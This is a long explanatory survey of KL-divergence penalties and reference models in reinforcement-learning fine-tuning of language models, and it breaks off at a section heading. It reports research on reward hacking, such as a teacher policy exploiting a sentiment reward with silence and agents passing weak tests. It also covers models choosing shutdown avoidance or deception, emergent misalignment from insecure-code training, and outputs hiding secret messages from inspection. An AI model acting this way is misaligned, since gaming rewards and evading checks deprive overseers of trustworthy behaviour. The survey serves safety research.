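Every bound on harm described so far depends on how often the baseline itself does something dangerous. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that developers can't safely assume this is rare, even if the baseline learned from people who would never do such things. The baseline is usually a model trained to predict what those trusted people would do. Where it is uncertain, it gives some probability to actions they would never take, and reinforcement learning can select for those actions.

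### The predictor and the person

Let $\tau$ be the trusted person's behaviour, $\rho$ the predictor that serves as the reference model, and $\pi$ the trained policy. Training the predictor on the person's behaviour makes $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\rho)$ small, and the drift penalty makes $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\rho)$ small. An overseer wants $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$ to be small, but the other two don't guarantee it. The order of the arguments matters because $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\rho)$ averages over what the person does, and so hardly changes if the predictor assigns a little probability to something she never does.

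Suppose that in a new situation the person would do X with probability one in a billion, but an uncertain predictor assigns X a probability of one in a thousand. $\mathrm{KL}(\tau\,\|\,\rho)$ is only 0.001 nats, so the predictor is excellent by the measure used to train it. The table compares anchoring a policy to the predictor with anchoring it to the person.

| | Anchored to the predictor | Anchored to the person |
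|---|---|---|
| Baseline probability of X | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion |
| Drift of a policy that always does X | 6.9 nats | 20.7 nats |
| Final probability of X, if it earns $10\beta$ more reward than the alternatives | 96% | 0.002% |

The last row uses the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. With the same reward and penalty strength, X becomes almost certain under one anchor and stays very rare under the other. If the person would never do X, even an exact copy of the predictor has infinite KL divergence from her.

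### Why more data helps only slowly

Cohen and colleagues prove their main result for an idealized *Bayesian imitator*. It averages the predictions of many candidate models of the person, giving more weight to those that have predicted her better so far. In the version they study, called Solomonoff induction, the candidates are all possible computer programs, and a program of $n$ bits starts with a weight of $2^{-n}$, so simpler explanations start with more weight.

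Take an event that has never happened before, such as the agent being about to email the White House. For any candidate program, there is a variant that behaves identically until the event and then pursues as much reward as possible. The variant needs extra code to recognize the event, compute the reward and search for good actions. If this code takes $\Delta$ bits, the variant starts with at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the original. Both make the same predictions until the event, so earlier data cannot favour the original.

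When the event happens, at least a $2^{-\Delta}$ share of the imitator's prediction therefore comes from programs that pursue reward. A policy that pursues reward in the same way has a divergence from the imitator of at most

$$\Delta \log 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \text{ nats}$$

This adds little KL divergence because the instruction to maximize reward is short, however elaborate the resulting behaviour. The policy can also copy the imitator until the event, which uses none of its KL budget and leaves all of it for afterwards.

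How much drift this takes in practice depends on $\Delta$. If the extra code takes 1,000 bits, or 693 nats, it far exceeds a budget of 10 nats for one reply, so the theorem does not show that a budget that small is unsafe. But the theorem applies to total drift over the agent's lifetime. At the 0.4 nats per token that Ziegler and colleagues targeted, a policy would use 693 nats in about 1,700 tokens.

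More training data helps by making simple events less likely to be new. The simplest event that has yet to happen then takes longer to describe, which raises $\Delta$. Cohen and colleagues prove that the length of this description grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, so it grows even more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of the amount of data. The proof relies on events such as the clock reaching a particular step, and a step number like $10^{100}$ is easy to describe but extremely far off. The proof therefore doesn't show that a deployed system will soon meet a simple new event. Their example of self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets, is better evidence for that.

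Cohen and colleagues show that total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two policies give to any set of outcomes, is a worse limit than KL divergence, so they don't blame KL divergence in particular. A cap of 0.01 on total variation distance would let a policy put 1 percent of its probability on whatever behavior got the most reward, even if the anchor were the trusted person herself and she would never do it.

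### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues tested parts of the argument with Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral played a student in a written conversation, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning, with Mixtral as its reference model, played the teacher. A sentiment classifier scored each student reply from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the teacher received that score as its reward. Each conversation lasted 256 tokens.

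The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per token. The penalty was either too weak to constrain the policy once it found a rewarding strategy, or so strong that the policy learned nothing. They then built a policy network that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation and trained it with budgets of 10 and 20 nats.

With a divergence budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. Most of the divergence came in the first few turns. After several silences Mixtral predicted more silence, so staying silent added almost no further divergence. With 10 nats the teacher moved toward the same behaviour but couldn't keep it up reliably.

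When GPT-3.5 Turbo compared transcripts, it chose the untrained teacher over the 20-nat teacher 89 percent of the time and over the 10-nat teacher 85 percent of the time. Doubling the length of the conversation without raising the budget didn't weaken the effect. Empty replies stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 nats and became more frequent with 20, even though the average divergence per token fell. Developers who monitor only per-token divergence could miss this.

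The link to trusted behaviour is weaker. Ten nats correspond to a factor of about 22,000, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps answering with silence. They infer that the policy was more than 10 nats from the source of Mixtral's training data. That is plausible, but they didn't measure it. Without that inference, the experiment mainly shows a policy exploiting a crude reward within a modest budget, as Gao and colleagues had seen before. Cohen and colleagues add that this can take little divergence from the baseline because a simple pattern sustains itself once it has started.

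### "Don't do anything I mightn't do"

Anchoring to an ordinary predictor rules out only what the predictor is confident the person would never do. Cohen and colleagues propose ruling out anything the person might never do. They use an imitator from an earlier paper, *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021).

That imitator keeps a set of plausible models of the person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns to it. Suppose three plausible models give action A probabilities of 60, 70 and 90 percent, and action B the remaining 40, 30 and 10. The imitator takes A 60 percent of the time, takes B 10 percent of the time, and asks the person what to do the other 30 percent. In the earlier example, the imitator's probability for X stays at or below one in a billion if even one plausible model puts it that low.

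If the true model of the person is in the plausible set, the imitator never gives an action more probability than she does. Writing $\nu$ for the imitator, $\nu(a) \le \tau(a)$ for every action, and therefore

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu) \ge \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau)$$

A policy within 10 nats of this imitator is guaranteed to be within 10 nats of the person too, a guarantee that does not hold for an ordinary predictor.

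The drawback is that someone has to be available to answer. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that requests for help become rarer over time. They also simulated a travel agent's assistant that learned three clients' tastes in restaurants. Over 32,768 steps, roughly 12,000 of which needed a recommendation, the assistant asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client left. The theorem is far too loose to predict this result. With about 531,000 equally likely candidate models, its upper bound on the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking is about $10^{50}$, but that sum can't exceed 32,768 over those steps.

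The guarantee also holds only if the true model is among the candidates and the plausibility threshold is low enough to keep it there. Nobody yet knows how to compute such an imitator at the scale of a language model. Cohen and colleagues suggest that a group of separately trained models might approximate it, but they are reluctant to recommend this when a catastrophe is possible, because the group might miss a plausible model.

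A related method already works with existing models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) presents an algorithm that picks one of several models at random, samples an output from it, and compares the probabilities that all the models give that output. With three models, at least two of them assumed safe, the algorithm accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the two lowest values divided by the average of all three. It always accepts an output to which all three models give the same probability. If one model gives an output 100 times the probability that each of the others does, the algorithm accepts it about 3 percent of the time. After $R$ rejections, the system gives no answer.

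The chance of an unsafe output is then at most $R$ times the average for the two safest models, and nobody has to know which two those are. But Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that even harmless language models may agree too rarely for this to be practical. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) objects that frequent refusals make the system less useful.

Both methods also restrict what a system can achieve. In the LessWrong thread *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, one commenter wrote that the plan works only until people want an AI to do something they couldn't do themselves. For example, people can recognize a cure for malaria as good even if they wouldn't have tried the steps that led to it. Another replied that anyone who can extrapolate reward to a new situation can probably extrapolate normal behaviour too. Cohen and colleagues partly accept the objection, and expect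 their approach to allow performance somewhat above human level but not the best a machine could achieve.

### How well real models fit the theory

Language models meet some of the theorem's assumptions. They give every token some probability, so they rule nothing out, and the experiment suggests that they tend to keep giving weight to simple patterns. But they don't weigh every possible program, and the theorem also assumes a policy that can find near-optimal strategies. Cohen and colleagues wrote in 2024 that both Mixtral and their reinforcement learning were too weak to show the full failure.

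In robotics, some predictors have the opposite fault and are too confident where they have little data. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu et al., 2022) studied neural networks that imitate expert movements by predicting an average action and a spread $\sigma$ around it. Away from the demonstrations, the spread should have been wide, but it collapsed toward zero. The penalty for choosing a different action grows with $1/\sigma^2$, so shrinking the spread from 1 to 0.1 makes the penalty for the same difference 100 times as large. The penalty was therefore strongest where the predictions were poor, and learning became slow and unstable. Replacing the network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model whose uncertainty grows away from its data, fixed this.

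This is evidence that some learned predictors are overconfident rather than humble, but overconfident predictors are no more trustworthy. Correcting the overconfidence can also bring back the problem that Cohen and colleagues describe. *Posterior Behavioral Cloning* (Wagenmaker, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains robot policies to reflect uncertainty about the demonstrator, so that they try a wider range of actions where demonstrations are scarce. If a robot has four possible actions and has seen ten demonstrations in some situation, all of the first action, plain imitation gives the other three a probability of zero. A policy that takes any of those three then has an infinite KL divergence from the baseline. A Bayesian who starts with no preference among the actions gives each of the three a probability of 1 in 14, so a policy that always takes one of them has a divergence of only 2.6 nats.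 The wider range made later reinforcement learning more effective, in simulation and on real robots, because the policy could discover good actions that plain imitation had excluded, but it could discover bad actions in the same way.

Defenders of learned baselines can reply that the predictor may be safe when people use it directly. Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that even advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. The danger in the first argument comes from optimizing on top of the imitator, and it depends heavily on the optimization method. In the example with X, best-of-16 sampling from the predictor would produce X at most 1.6 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the KL-penalized policy. That rate may be acceptable for a minor harm, but it is up to 16 million times the person's own rate.

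### Faults learned from the training data

A predictor can also be accurate about a source that nobody should trust. Language models learn from web text, which includes a great deal about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) tested whether such text affects behaviour by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. Each model chose between two actions in thousands of scenarios, and one of the two was misaligned, such as avoiding shutdown or deceiving evaluators. The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action before any training as assistants. The researchers had written synthetic documents about the first set of scenarios but not the second.

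| Training data | First set of scenarios | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The added stories made up only about 1 percent of the data. Since random guessing would give 50 percent, the first row may partly reflect a small model's lack of any firm tendency rather than a preference for misbehaviour. But the difference between 45 and 9 percent is too large to dismiss, and it persisted after Tice and colleagues gave the models identical further training, including DPO. With a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 34 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for the model whose data included text about well-behaved AI. The model with added stories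 of misaligned AI ended up better than the one trained on ordinary text, so a worse baseline doesn't always produce a worse final model.

Reward models also inherit tendencies from the language models they are built on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) examined ten leading reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Llama-based models tended to favour words about individual achievement and freedom, while the Gemma-based models tended to favour words about love and relationships. The researchers found the same difference in the original language models.

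Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models from both starting points on identical data. The gap narrowed with more data, but largely removing it took roughly 100,000 human preferences. The gap was still striking in two reward models that other researchers had trained on more than 630,000 preferences, using the method described earlier that limits drift inside the network. Christian and colleagues think limiting the drift may have preserved the bias, but no controlled comparison has tested this.

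Neither preference is a fault in itself, but the developers didn't choose either one. Such a preference could also count twice. If the reference model makes one answer twice as likely as another, and a reward model with the same bias scores that answer $0.69\beta$ higher, the best policy makes it four times as likely. The penalty can't correct an error that the reward model and the reference model share. Consensus between models has the same weakness if they all learned the error from similar web text.

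### Checks that could justify trust

Cohen and colleagues require a trusted source only to avoid the particular outcomes that worry the designers. A developer can test for this, but sampling alone provides limited evidence. To be 95 percent confident that a baseline does something less than once in a million times, a developer needs about 3 million samples without an instance of it. The samples would also have to come from the kind of situation the system will face, which is difficult when the worry is about new situations.

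With a language model, the developer can check more directly by writing out a harmful reply and computing how likely the baseline is to produce it, without waiting for it to appear. This check covers only the wordings that somebody thinks of, so the total probability of harm may be much higher. Given the Mixtral experiment, it would also be sensible to measure how many nats it takes to start a simple bad pattern, such as silence, and how many to keep it going.

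The scenarios from Tice and colleagues are a reasonable start for testing broader tendencies. The researchers varied the wording and the order of the answers, and kept a set of scenarios that the added documents didn't cover. For a reward model, Christian and colleagues scored every token in the vocabulary as an answer to 54 value-laden prompts, which covers all one-token answers to those prompts but reveals little about longer ones. Robot designers can check whether their predictor becomes less certain away from its demonstrations, as Rudner and colleagues did.

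Reading a baseline's outputs isn't enough to tell whether it deserves trust, because a model can hide a message in an image or a flaw in a program so well that no inspection would find it. Kalai and colleagues give the example of three similar pictures of a horse in a meadow, one of which secretly encodes a made-up credit card number. All three look equally harmless, but the model that produced the encoded picture assigns it a much higher probability than the other two models do.

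## The view that a fixed anchor costs more than it gives

People who train reasoning models usually want the trained policy to end up far from its baseline. A reasoning model works through a problem in a long chain of thought before it answers, and the baseline may hardly do this. In 2025, several teams concluded that a penalty for drifting from the baseline mostly hindered training, and they removed it.

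### The case for removing the penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a report by researchers at ByteDance, Tsinghua University and the University of Hong Kong, argued that limiting drift is unnecessary when training a model for long reasoning. Training on human preferences aims to adjust a model's behaviour without moving it far from its start, but a model that learns long reasoning moves far anyway. Other papers, including *UloRL* (2025), soon adopted this argument. The *DAPO* researchers also had less reason to fear reward hacking, because they used no learned reward model. They rewrote competition problems so that every answer was a whole number, and a simple rule gave 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one.

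Their base model, with 32 billion parameters, solved almost none of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. After training, it solved 50 percent, compared with 30 percent for an ordinary GRPO run. The researchers attribute the gain to five changes, which don't include removing the penalty. Their results show that training can succeed without a penalty, but not that a penalty would have hurt.

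The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) compares training with and without a penalty on divergence from the reference model. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a $\beta$ of 0.001, then continued from that checkpoint both with the penalty and without it. With the penalty, the policy's divergence from the reference fell quickly toward zero, and its AIME score stalled. The team set $\beta$ to zero for every model it released. This was one pair of runs at one penalty strength, but it tested the disputed point directly.

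Even a $\beta$ of 0.001 can produce a large penalty on a long answer, because the penalty adds up over tokens. If a policy drifts by 0.1 nats per token over an answer of 10,000 tokens, the total drift is 1,000 nats and the penalty is 1 point. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones earn 0, that penalty would cancel the reward for a correct answer.

The reference model also takes up GPU memory. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which describes a model for science and mathematics problems, dropped the penalty because the two GPUs available didn't have enough memory for both the policy and the reference model.

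The weakest part of the case is the assumption that automatic checkers are hard to fool. In *Tmax*, Ivison, Yin and colleagues (2026) generated thousands of command-line tasks for agents, each with its own automatic test. A language model reviewed the tasks and judged that 76 percent of the tests were too weak to enforce a correct solution and that 11 percent of the tasks leaked the answer. After the researchers repaired the tasks, the same training produced an agent that solved 65.6 percent of one benchmark, up from 59.8 percent. They think the agent had probably relied less on shortcuts.

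"Automatically checked" can therefore mean anything from comparing two whole numbers to running a flimsy test. The argument for removing the penalty is much stronger when the check is a comparison of numbers. The earlier mathematics results from Ackermann and colleagues fit this pattern. The KL penalty hurt a small model when a fixed rule scored its answers and helped it when a language model judged them.

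### Runs that failed without it

Other teams found that they needed the penalty. Liao, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training*, trained small models to answer questions about rooms shown in videos, such as how far apart two objects were. Training easily collapsed without a penalty, and a penalty weight $\beta$ of just 0.0001 prevented this. They suggest that the cause may be specific to this kind of task. Even with a penalty, the model sometimes hacked an added reward for longer responses by inserting extra formatting tags with no useful reasoning inside.

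*ReToolSQL* (2026), which describes a system that writes database queries, reports a slower failure. Without a penalty, the model's outputs became less and less varied, and its accuracy stopped improving. With $\beta$ set to 0.005 for the first 40 steps, 0.001 for the next 40 and zero after that, outputs stayed varied for longer and accuracy rose well past the earlier plateau. The penalty helped by preserving variety early in training, and the final model did not need to stay near its starting point.

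Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on chat and programming tasks with and without a fixed penalty for drifting from the reference model. Reward levelled off early with the penalty, while without it reward rose for a while and then collapsed. Their alternative method has the reference model lightly edit each answer and trains the policy toward the edited version if that version scores higher. Under this method, reward kept rising even as the policy moved steadily away from its starting point.

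Some training collapses probably have causes that a penalty only masks. According to Lambert, who worked on Tmax, a small KL penalty made collapses less severe but also lowered the reward, so the final recipe used none. Ivison and colleagues stabilized training in other ways, such as using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer and more attempts at each problem. More reliable machines for running the agents' commands could be the difference between a collapse at 300 steps and smooth training to 1,000.

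### Resetting the reference

A developer can also keep the penalty and move the anchor. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained in eight successive runs, about 16,000 GPU-hours in all, with a $\beta$ of 0.0001. The researchers found that the penalty gradually came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. When scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving, they did a *reference reset*, replacing the reference model with a copy of the current policy, and training then made progress again. They also changed the data, the rewards and the maximum answer length between runs, so their results don't isolate the effect of the resets.

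The NVIDIA team argued that dropping the penalty suits base models that have had no supervised fine-tuning, whereas theirs could already write coherent reasoning. The Skywork result doesn't fit that explanation well, because that team also started from a model fine-tuned on reasoning, and it did better without a penalty. However, Skywork's $\beta$ was ten times as large as NVIDIA's, and its reference stayed fixed. Both results are consistent with the view that a fixed anchor eventually hinders training.

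Resets have a precise effect on the policy that training aims at. Suppose the reward stays the same and each stage reaches its best policy. The first stage multiplies each baseline probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. After a reset, the second stage multiplies the result by the same factor again. After $k$ stages,

$$\pi_k(y) \propto \rho(y)\,e^{k\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Ackermann and colleagues show that the policy after $k$ stages is the best policy for a single stage with a penalty strength of $\beta/k$. For example, five stages at $\beta = 5$ produce the same policy as one stage at $\beta = 1$.

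In the earlier example with three responses, the rare response had a baseline probability of 0.1 percent and a measured reward of 10. The table shows that response at each of five stages, with $\beta = 5$.

| Stages completed | Equivalent single β | Probability of rare response | KL from that stage's reference (nats) | KL from original baseline (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.01 | 0.01 |
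| 2 | 2.5 | 4.5% | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 1.67 | 24.5% | 0.24 | 1.17 |
| 4 | 1.25 | 68.6% | 0.43 | 4.14 |
| 5 | 1 | 93.6% | 0.19 | 6.23 |

An overseer who logged only the divergence from the current reference would never see more than 0.43 nats. Adding up the divergences from the five stages would give her only 0.92 nats, even though the final policy is 6.23 nats from the original baseline. This gap is possible because KL divergences don't add up along a path as distances do.

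The ceiling on each output's probability weakens in the same way. With rewards between 0 and 10 and $\beta = 5$, one stage can make an output at most 7.4 times as likely. Five stages can make it up to about 22,000 times as likely, and if the number of resets is unlimited, there is no ceiling.

After the first reset, the penalty keeps the policy near a new reference instead of the original baseline, and that reference is trusted only if someone has tested it again. The NVIDIA researchers recommend resets especially after a sudden rise in divergence or a fall in validation scores. This timing makes sense if the goal is to keep learning, but it can make the problem worse because the code stops penalizing a large departure soon after it happens. A developer who wants both resets and a trusted start could store the original baseline, measure total drift from it and repeat the safety tests before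 each reset.

### Why resets can beat a weaker penalty

Ackermann and colleagues found that training with resets reached a higher true reward than any fixed $\beta$ they tried, although the formula alone suggests that a smaller $\beta$ could replace the resets. They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts, using a larger reward model to stand in for true reward. One run of a 1-billion-parameter model had a $\beta$ of 0.3 and a reset every 200 steps, and another had a $\beta$ of 0.06 and no resets. By step 1,200 their measured rewards were about the same, as the formula predicts, but the run with resets had a clearly higher true reward.

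Their explanation is that at the start of each stage, the measured reward climbs fast and the gradient is large. If training continues after the reward levels off, the gradient shrinks and the policy settles in a flatter region, where the reward model scores the policy's outputs more accurately. The next stage starts from there, and its penalty keeps the policy near that region. Resets would therefore indirectly achieve what gradient regularization aims for.

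A further experiment supports this. The researchers kept the original reference and lowered $\beta$ to a half, a third and so on of its initial value whenever a reset would have occurred. In theory, this gives the same best policy at every stage as resetting. It worked better than a constant $\beta$ but not as well as the resets.

Resets don't always help. On the Reddit task, they raised the share of summaries preferred to the reference summaries from 62.2 to 78.1 percent for the 1-billion-parameter model, but one of the four models tested did slightly worse with them (82.0 percent, down from 82.5). On general instructions, a 3-billion-parameter model won fewer comparisons with resets (49.2 percent) than with an ordinary KL penalty (52.8 percent).

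### Staying close without a penalty

Developers who drop the penalty may still get some of its effect, because models trained with reinforcement learning tend to stay near their starting point anyway. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy example answers. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model to do mathematics, answer chemistry questions and use software tools, and a robot model to pick up a can. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO with no KL penalty. When the two methods reached the same skill at the new task, the models trained with reinforcement learning had moved less from the original and kept more of their old abilities.

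Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 40 percent of the time, another correct answer 10 percent of the time and wrong answers otherwise. Reinforcement learning samples from the model, so it mostly strengthens correct answers the model already gives. Discarding the wrong answers and rescaling the rest gives 80 and 20 percent. The resulting model is 0.69 nats from the original, the smallest divergence possible for a model that is always right. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to copy its examples. If every example contains the second answer, the model ends up 2.3 nats away.

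Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, reinforcement learning with a pass-or-fail reward converges to the always-passing policy closest to the original. The proof treats training as repeatedly keeping the successful samples and refitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps tend to strengthen the more common answer faster, so a real run can end up somewhat further away. A policy that gave only the first answer would be 0.92 nats from the original. The objective itself doesn't favour closeness either, since, as Dymetman points out, it doesn't include the baseline when $\beta$ is zero.

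Even the closest successful policy can be far from the baseline. If a model solves a problem one time in a thousand, any policy that always solves it is at least 6.9 nats away. This implicit anchoring is therefore weakest in the situation *DAPO* describes, where the base model can barely do the task. The anchoring also preserves flaws that the checker misses. If 1 percent of a baseline's answers are correct and another 1 percent are hacks that pass the check, the closest policy that always passes will hack half the time.

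Shenfeld and colleagues also found that a model's forward KL divergence from the original, measured on the new task, predicted how much it had forgotten. A simple curve explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-classification experiment and 71 percent in the language models. Changes in the weights predicted forgetting much less well. When the researchers trained a model only on its own correct answers, with no penalty for wrong ones, it moved about as little as with GRPO, so the important factor seemed to be learning from its own outputs. In the image experiment, supervised training on labels chosen to be as close as possible to the original model's predictions caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

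Later work complicates that explanation. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026) trained smaller models to imitate larger ones and changed one factor at a time, whereas many earlier comparisons had changed several at once. Forgetting depended mainly on the learning rate and less on whether the text came from the smaller or the larger model. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) examines a method in which a model learns from its own outputs but imitates a version of itself that is given extra information. That method isn't biased toward the closest solution, because the better-informed version may favor one style or line of reasoning among many equally correct ones.

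The amount of drift doesn't fully determine how much a model forgets either. In a small experiment in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026), two training methods moved a model almost equally far by another measure of drift, but the model kept 83 percent of its earlier performance with one and 95 percent with the other. Supervised fine-tuning can also do well when the examples resemble what the model would have written. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model fine-tuned on answers from a larger Qwen model beat the reinforcement-learning models on a hard science test outside its training tasks. A Gemma model trained on the same answers forgot much more.

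These studies measured whether models lost old abilities and did not test for new harmful behaviours. Reinforcement learning's tendency to keep a model close to its starting point is a reason to expect less damage from removing the drift penalty, but an overseer cannot rely on that tendency to limit drift.

### Practice in late 2026

By 2026, open reports on training with automatically checked rewards usually described no KL penalty toward the starting model. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model trained without the penalty, says that recent large open systems had converged on omitting it. In October, *Terminal-RSI* (2026) described another command-line agent trained without one. Ackermann and colleagues note that the Chinese company Moonshot AI kept the penalty in a 2025 Kimi model for training stability. According to Lambert, the company's later recipes,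 from Kimi K2 to K3, have neither a penalty nor a reference model. ReToolSQL's temporary penalty is an exception. A penalty is still usual in training with learned reward models.

Lambert says regularization is coming back for agents that use tools, but with a different purpose. Large training systems generate answers with one copy of the model and update another. On long tasks, the generating copy can be several updates out of date, and the software that runs it may compute slightly different probabilities. Training becomes unstable when the two copies' probabilities differ too much. In Tmax, instability grew once agents took more than 10 turns per task and was absent below 5. Many recipes now ignore tokens whose probabilities differ greatly between the copies.

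These limits compare a policy with a recent version of itself, so they don't keep it near its starting point. The *DAPO* recipe, for example, stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 28 percent per batch. A token whose probability rose 28 percent on every batch would go from one in a million to more than one half in 54 batches.

The same terms can refer to drift from a fixed baseline or from a recent version of the policy. *Ratio-Free Policy Optimization* (2026) uses "policy drift" to mean how far the policy moves within a single batch. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO failed without a KL penalty when rewards were sparse, but that penalty pulled the policy toward the version that had just generated the data. The models in that experiment started from scratch, so they had no trusted baseline to stay near.

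Closed laboratories disclose less. *DAPO* said in 2025 that OpenAI's announcement of its reasoning model o1 and DeepSeek's report on R1 had concealed key details of the training. Outsiders generally can't find out whether a closed model's training included a drift penalty, how strong the penalty was, which model served as the reference, or whether the developers reset that reference. Nor can they tell how far the released model has moved from the last thoroughly tested version.

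## Does small drift rule out broad misbehaviour?

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on about 6,000 answers to ordinary coding requests. The code had security holes that the answers didn't mention. The models learned to write insecure code, and they also began to give harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that suggested self-harm in response to an everyday lifestyle question.

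Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*. It tests the expectation that a slightly changed model will behave much as it did before, even on subjects its training never touched. People who think a drift penalty bounds harm rely on that expectation.

### How small a change is enough

Betley and colleagues saw the effect most clearly in GPT-4o and much less in Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Kaczér and colleagues report that Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and others later produced it consistently in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, using rank-1 LoRA adapters in only a few layers. An adapter is therefore not necessarily safe just because it can change a layer's output in only one direction.

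Soligo and colleagues also found in a 2026 paper that a model needs a smaller weight change to become generally misaligned than to become misaligned in only one domain. If that holds widely, a penalty on the size of weight changes could backfire by favouring general misalignment over narrow misalignment when both fit the same bad examples.

### A KL penalty during fine-tuning

Kaczér and colleagues tested several defences that a company could apply while customers fine-tune its models. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters on four datasets, one of insecure code and three of subtly harmful legal, medical and security advice. Each run used 5,400 examples. GPT-4o-mini scored the models' answers to 24 general questions. The researchers counted an answer as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 out of 100 for alignment.

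The KL penalty had a strength of 0.1 and measured how far the model had moved from the original model on the training examples. The table gives averages over the four datasets for the smaller model.

| Defence | Misaligned answers, general questions | Misaligned answers, trained domain | Incoherent answers, general questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.8% | 35.7% | 18.1% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 1.3% |
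| Feature-space penalty | 18.8% | 36.0% | 17.8% |
| Steering toward "evil" during training | 0.8% | 22.8% | 4.1% |
| "Evil" system prompt during training | 11.5% | 34.6% | 14.0% |
| Harmless data mixed in at random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 18.5% |
| Harmless data mixed in by selection | 1.0% | 36.3% | 13.4% |

The middle column shows how much of the narrow lesson the model learned. Kaczér and colleagues want this to stay high, because companies that sell fine-tuning want customers to be able to teach a model unusual things. The KL penalty did well on general questions but blocked nearly half of the narrow learning. With the larger model, it cut general misalignment from 30.3 to 2.8 percent and misalignment in the trained domain from 44.4 to 18.7 percent. Each figure comes from a single run per dataset.

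Steering adds a fixed vector, pointing from helpful toward malicious behaviour, to the model's activations during training. This reduces the training pressure on the weights to shift in that direction, and the developer removes the vector afterwards. Steering suppressed general misalignment more than the other defences did, but it prevented any improvement in a separate reinforcement-learning run on school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 66 to 91 percent without a defence and to 88 percent with a KL penalty of 0.1. With steering, it stayed at 66 percent or fell to 38, depending on the vector's strength.

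The feature-space penalty is applied to the squared difference between the two models' activations at every fifth layer. It had almost no effect at any of five strengths. It didn't slow the narrow learning either, so it was probably too weak to constrain anything, and a much stronger version might have a different effect.

Any defence that slows learning will look effective against broad misbehaviour. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that general misalignment usually grows as the loss on the narrow training data falls. They tried several learning-rate schedules, and none clearly improved general behaviour at the same loss. A fair test of a KL penalty therefore compares models that have learned the narrow task about equally well.

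The penalty passes that test on insecure code. At a strength of 0.03, it cut misaligned answers to general questions from 4.0 to 0.5 percent, while insecure answers to coding requests fell only from 51.6 to 50.2 percent. With bad legal advice, the same strength cut general misalignment only from 25.3 to 18.4 percent. Raising the strength to 0.3 removed the general misalignment, but the model then hardly learned the bad legal advice.

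### Harmless lessons that the penalty blocks

Kaczér and colleagues also invented an arithmetic task in which the operators swap meanings, so that "4 + 2" equals 8. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's accuracy to between 30 and 38 percent on the three swapped versions. With the KL penalty, accuracy stayed at its pre-training level of 0 or 1 percent. None of the other defences had this problem.

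Such a complete failure is surprising at a penalty strength of 0.1. Suppose the original model gives the newly correct symbol a probability of one in a million, and both the loss and the penalty are averaged over tokens. The best compromise between them then gives that symbol a probability of about 69 percent if the trained model comes first in the KL divergence, or 91 percent if the original comes first. The penalty may have been stronger in practice than 0.1, or the run may have ended too soon.

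The same penalty did not lower the score on a more realistic task, answering questions about texts in Faroese, a language with about 70,000 speakers. The original model scored zero, ordinary fine-tuning reached 41.6 percent, and fine-tuning with the KL penalty reached 44.6 percent. How often a drift penalty would frustrate real customers is still unknown.

### Traits that travel through numbers

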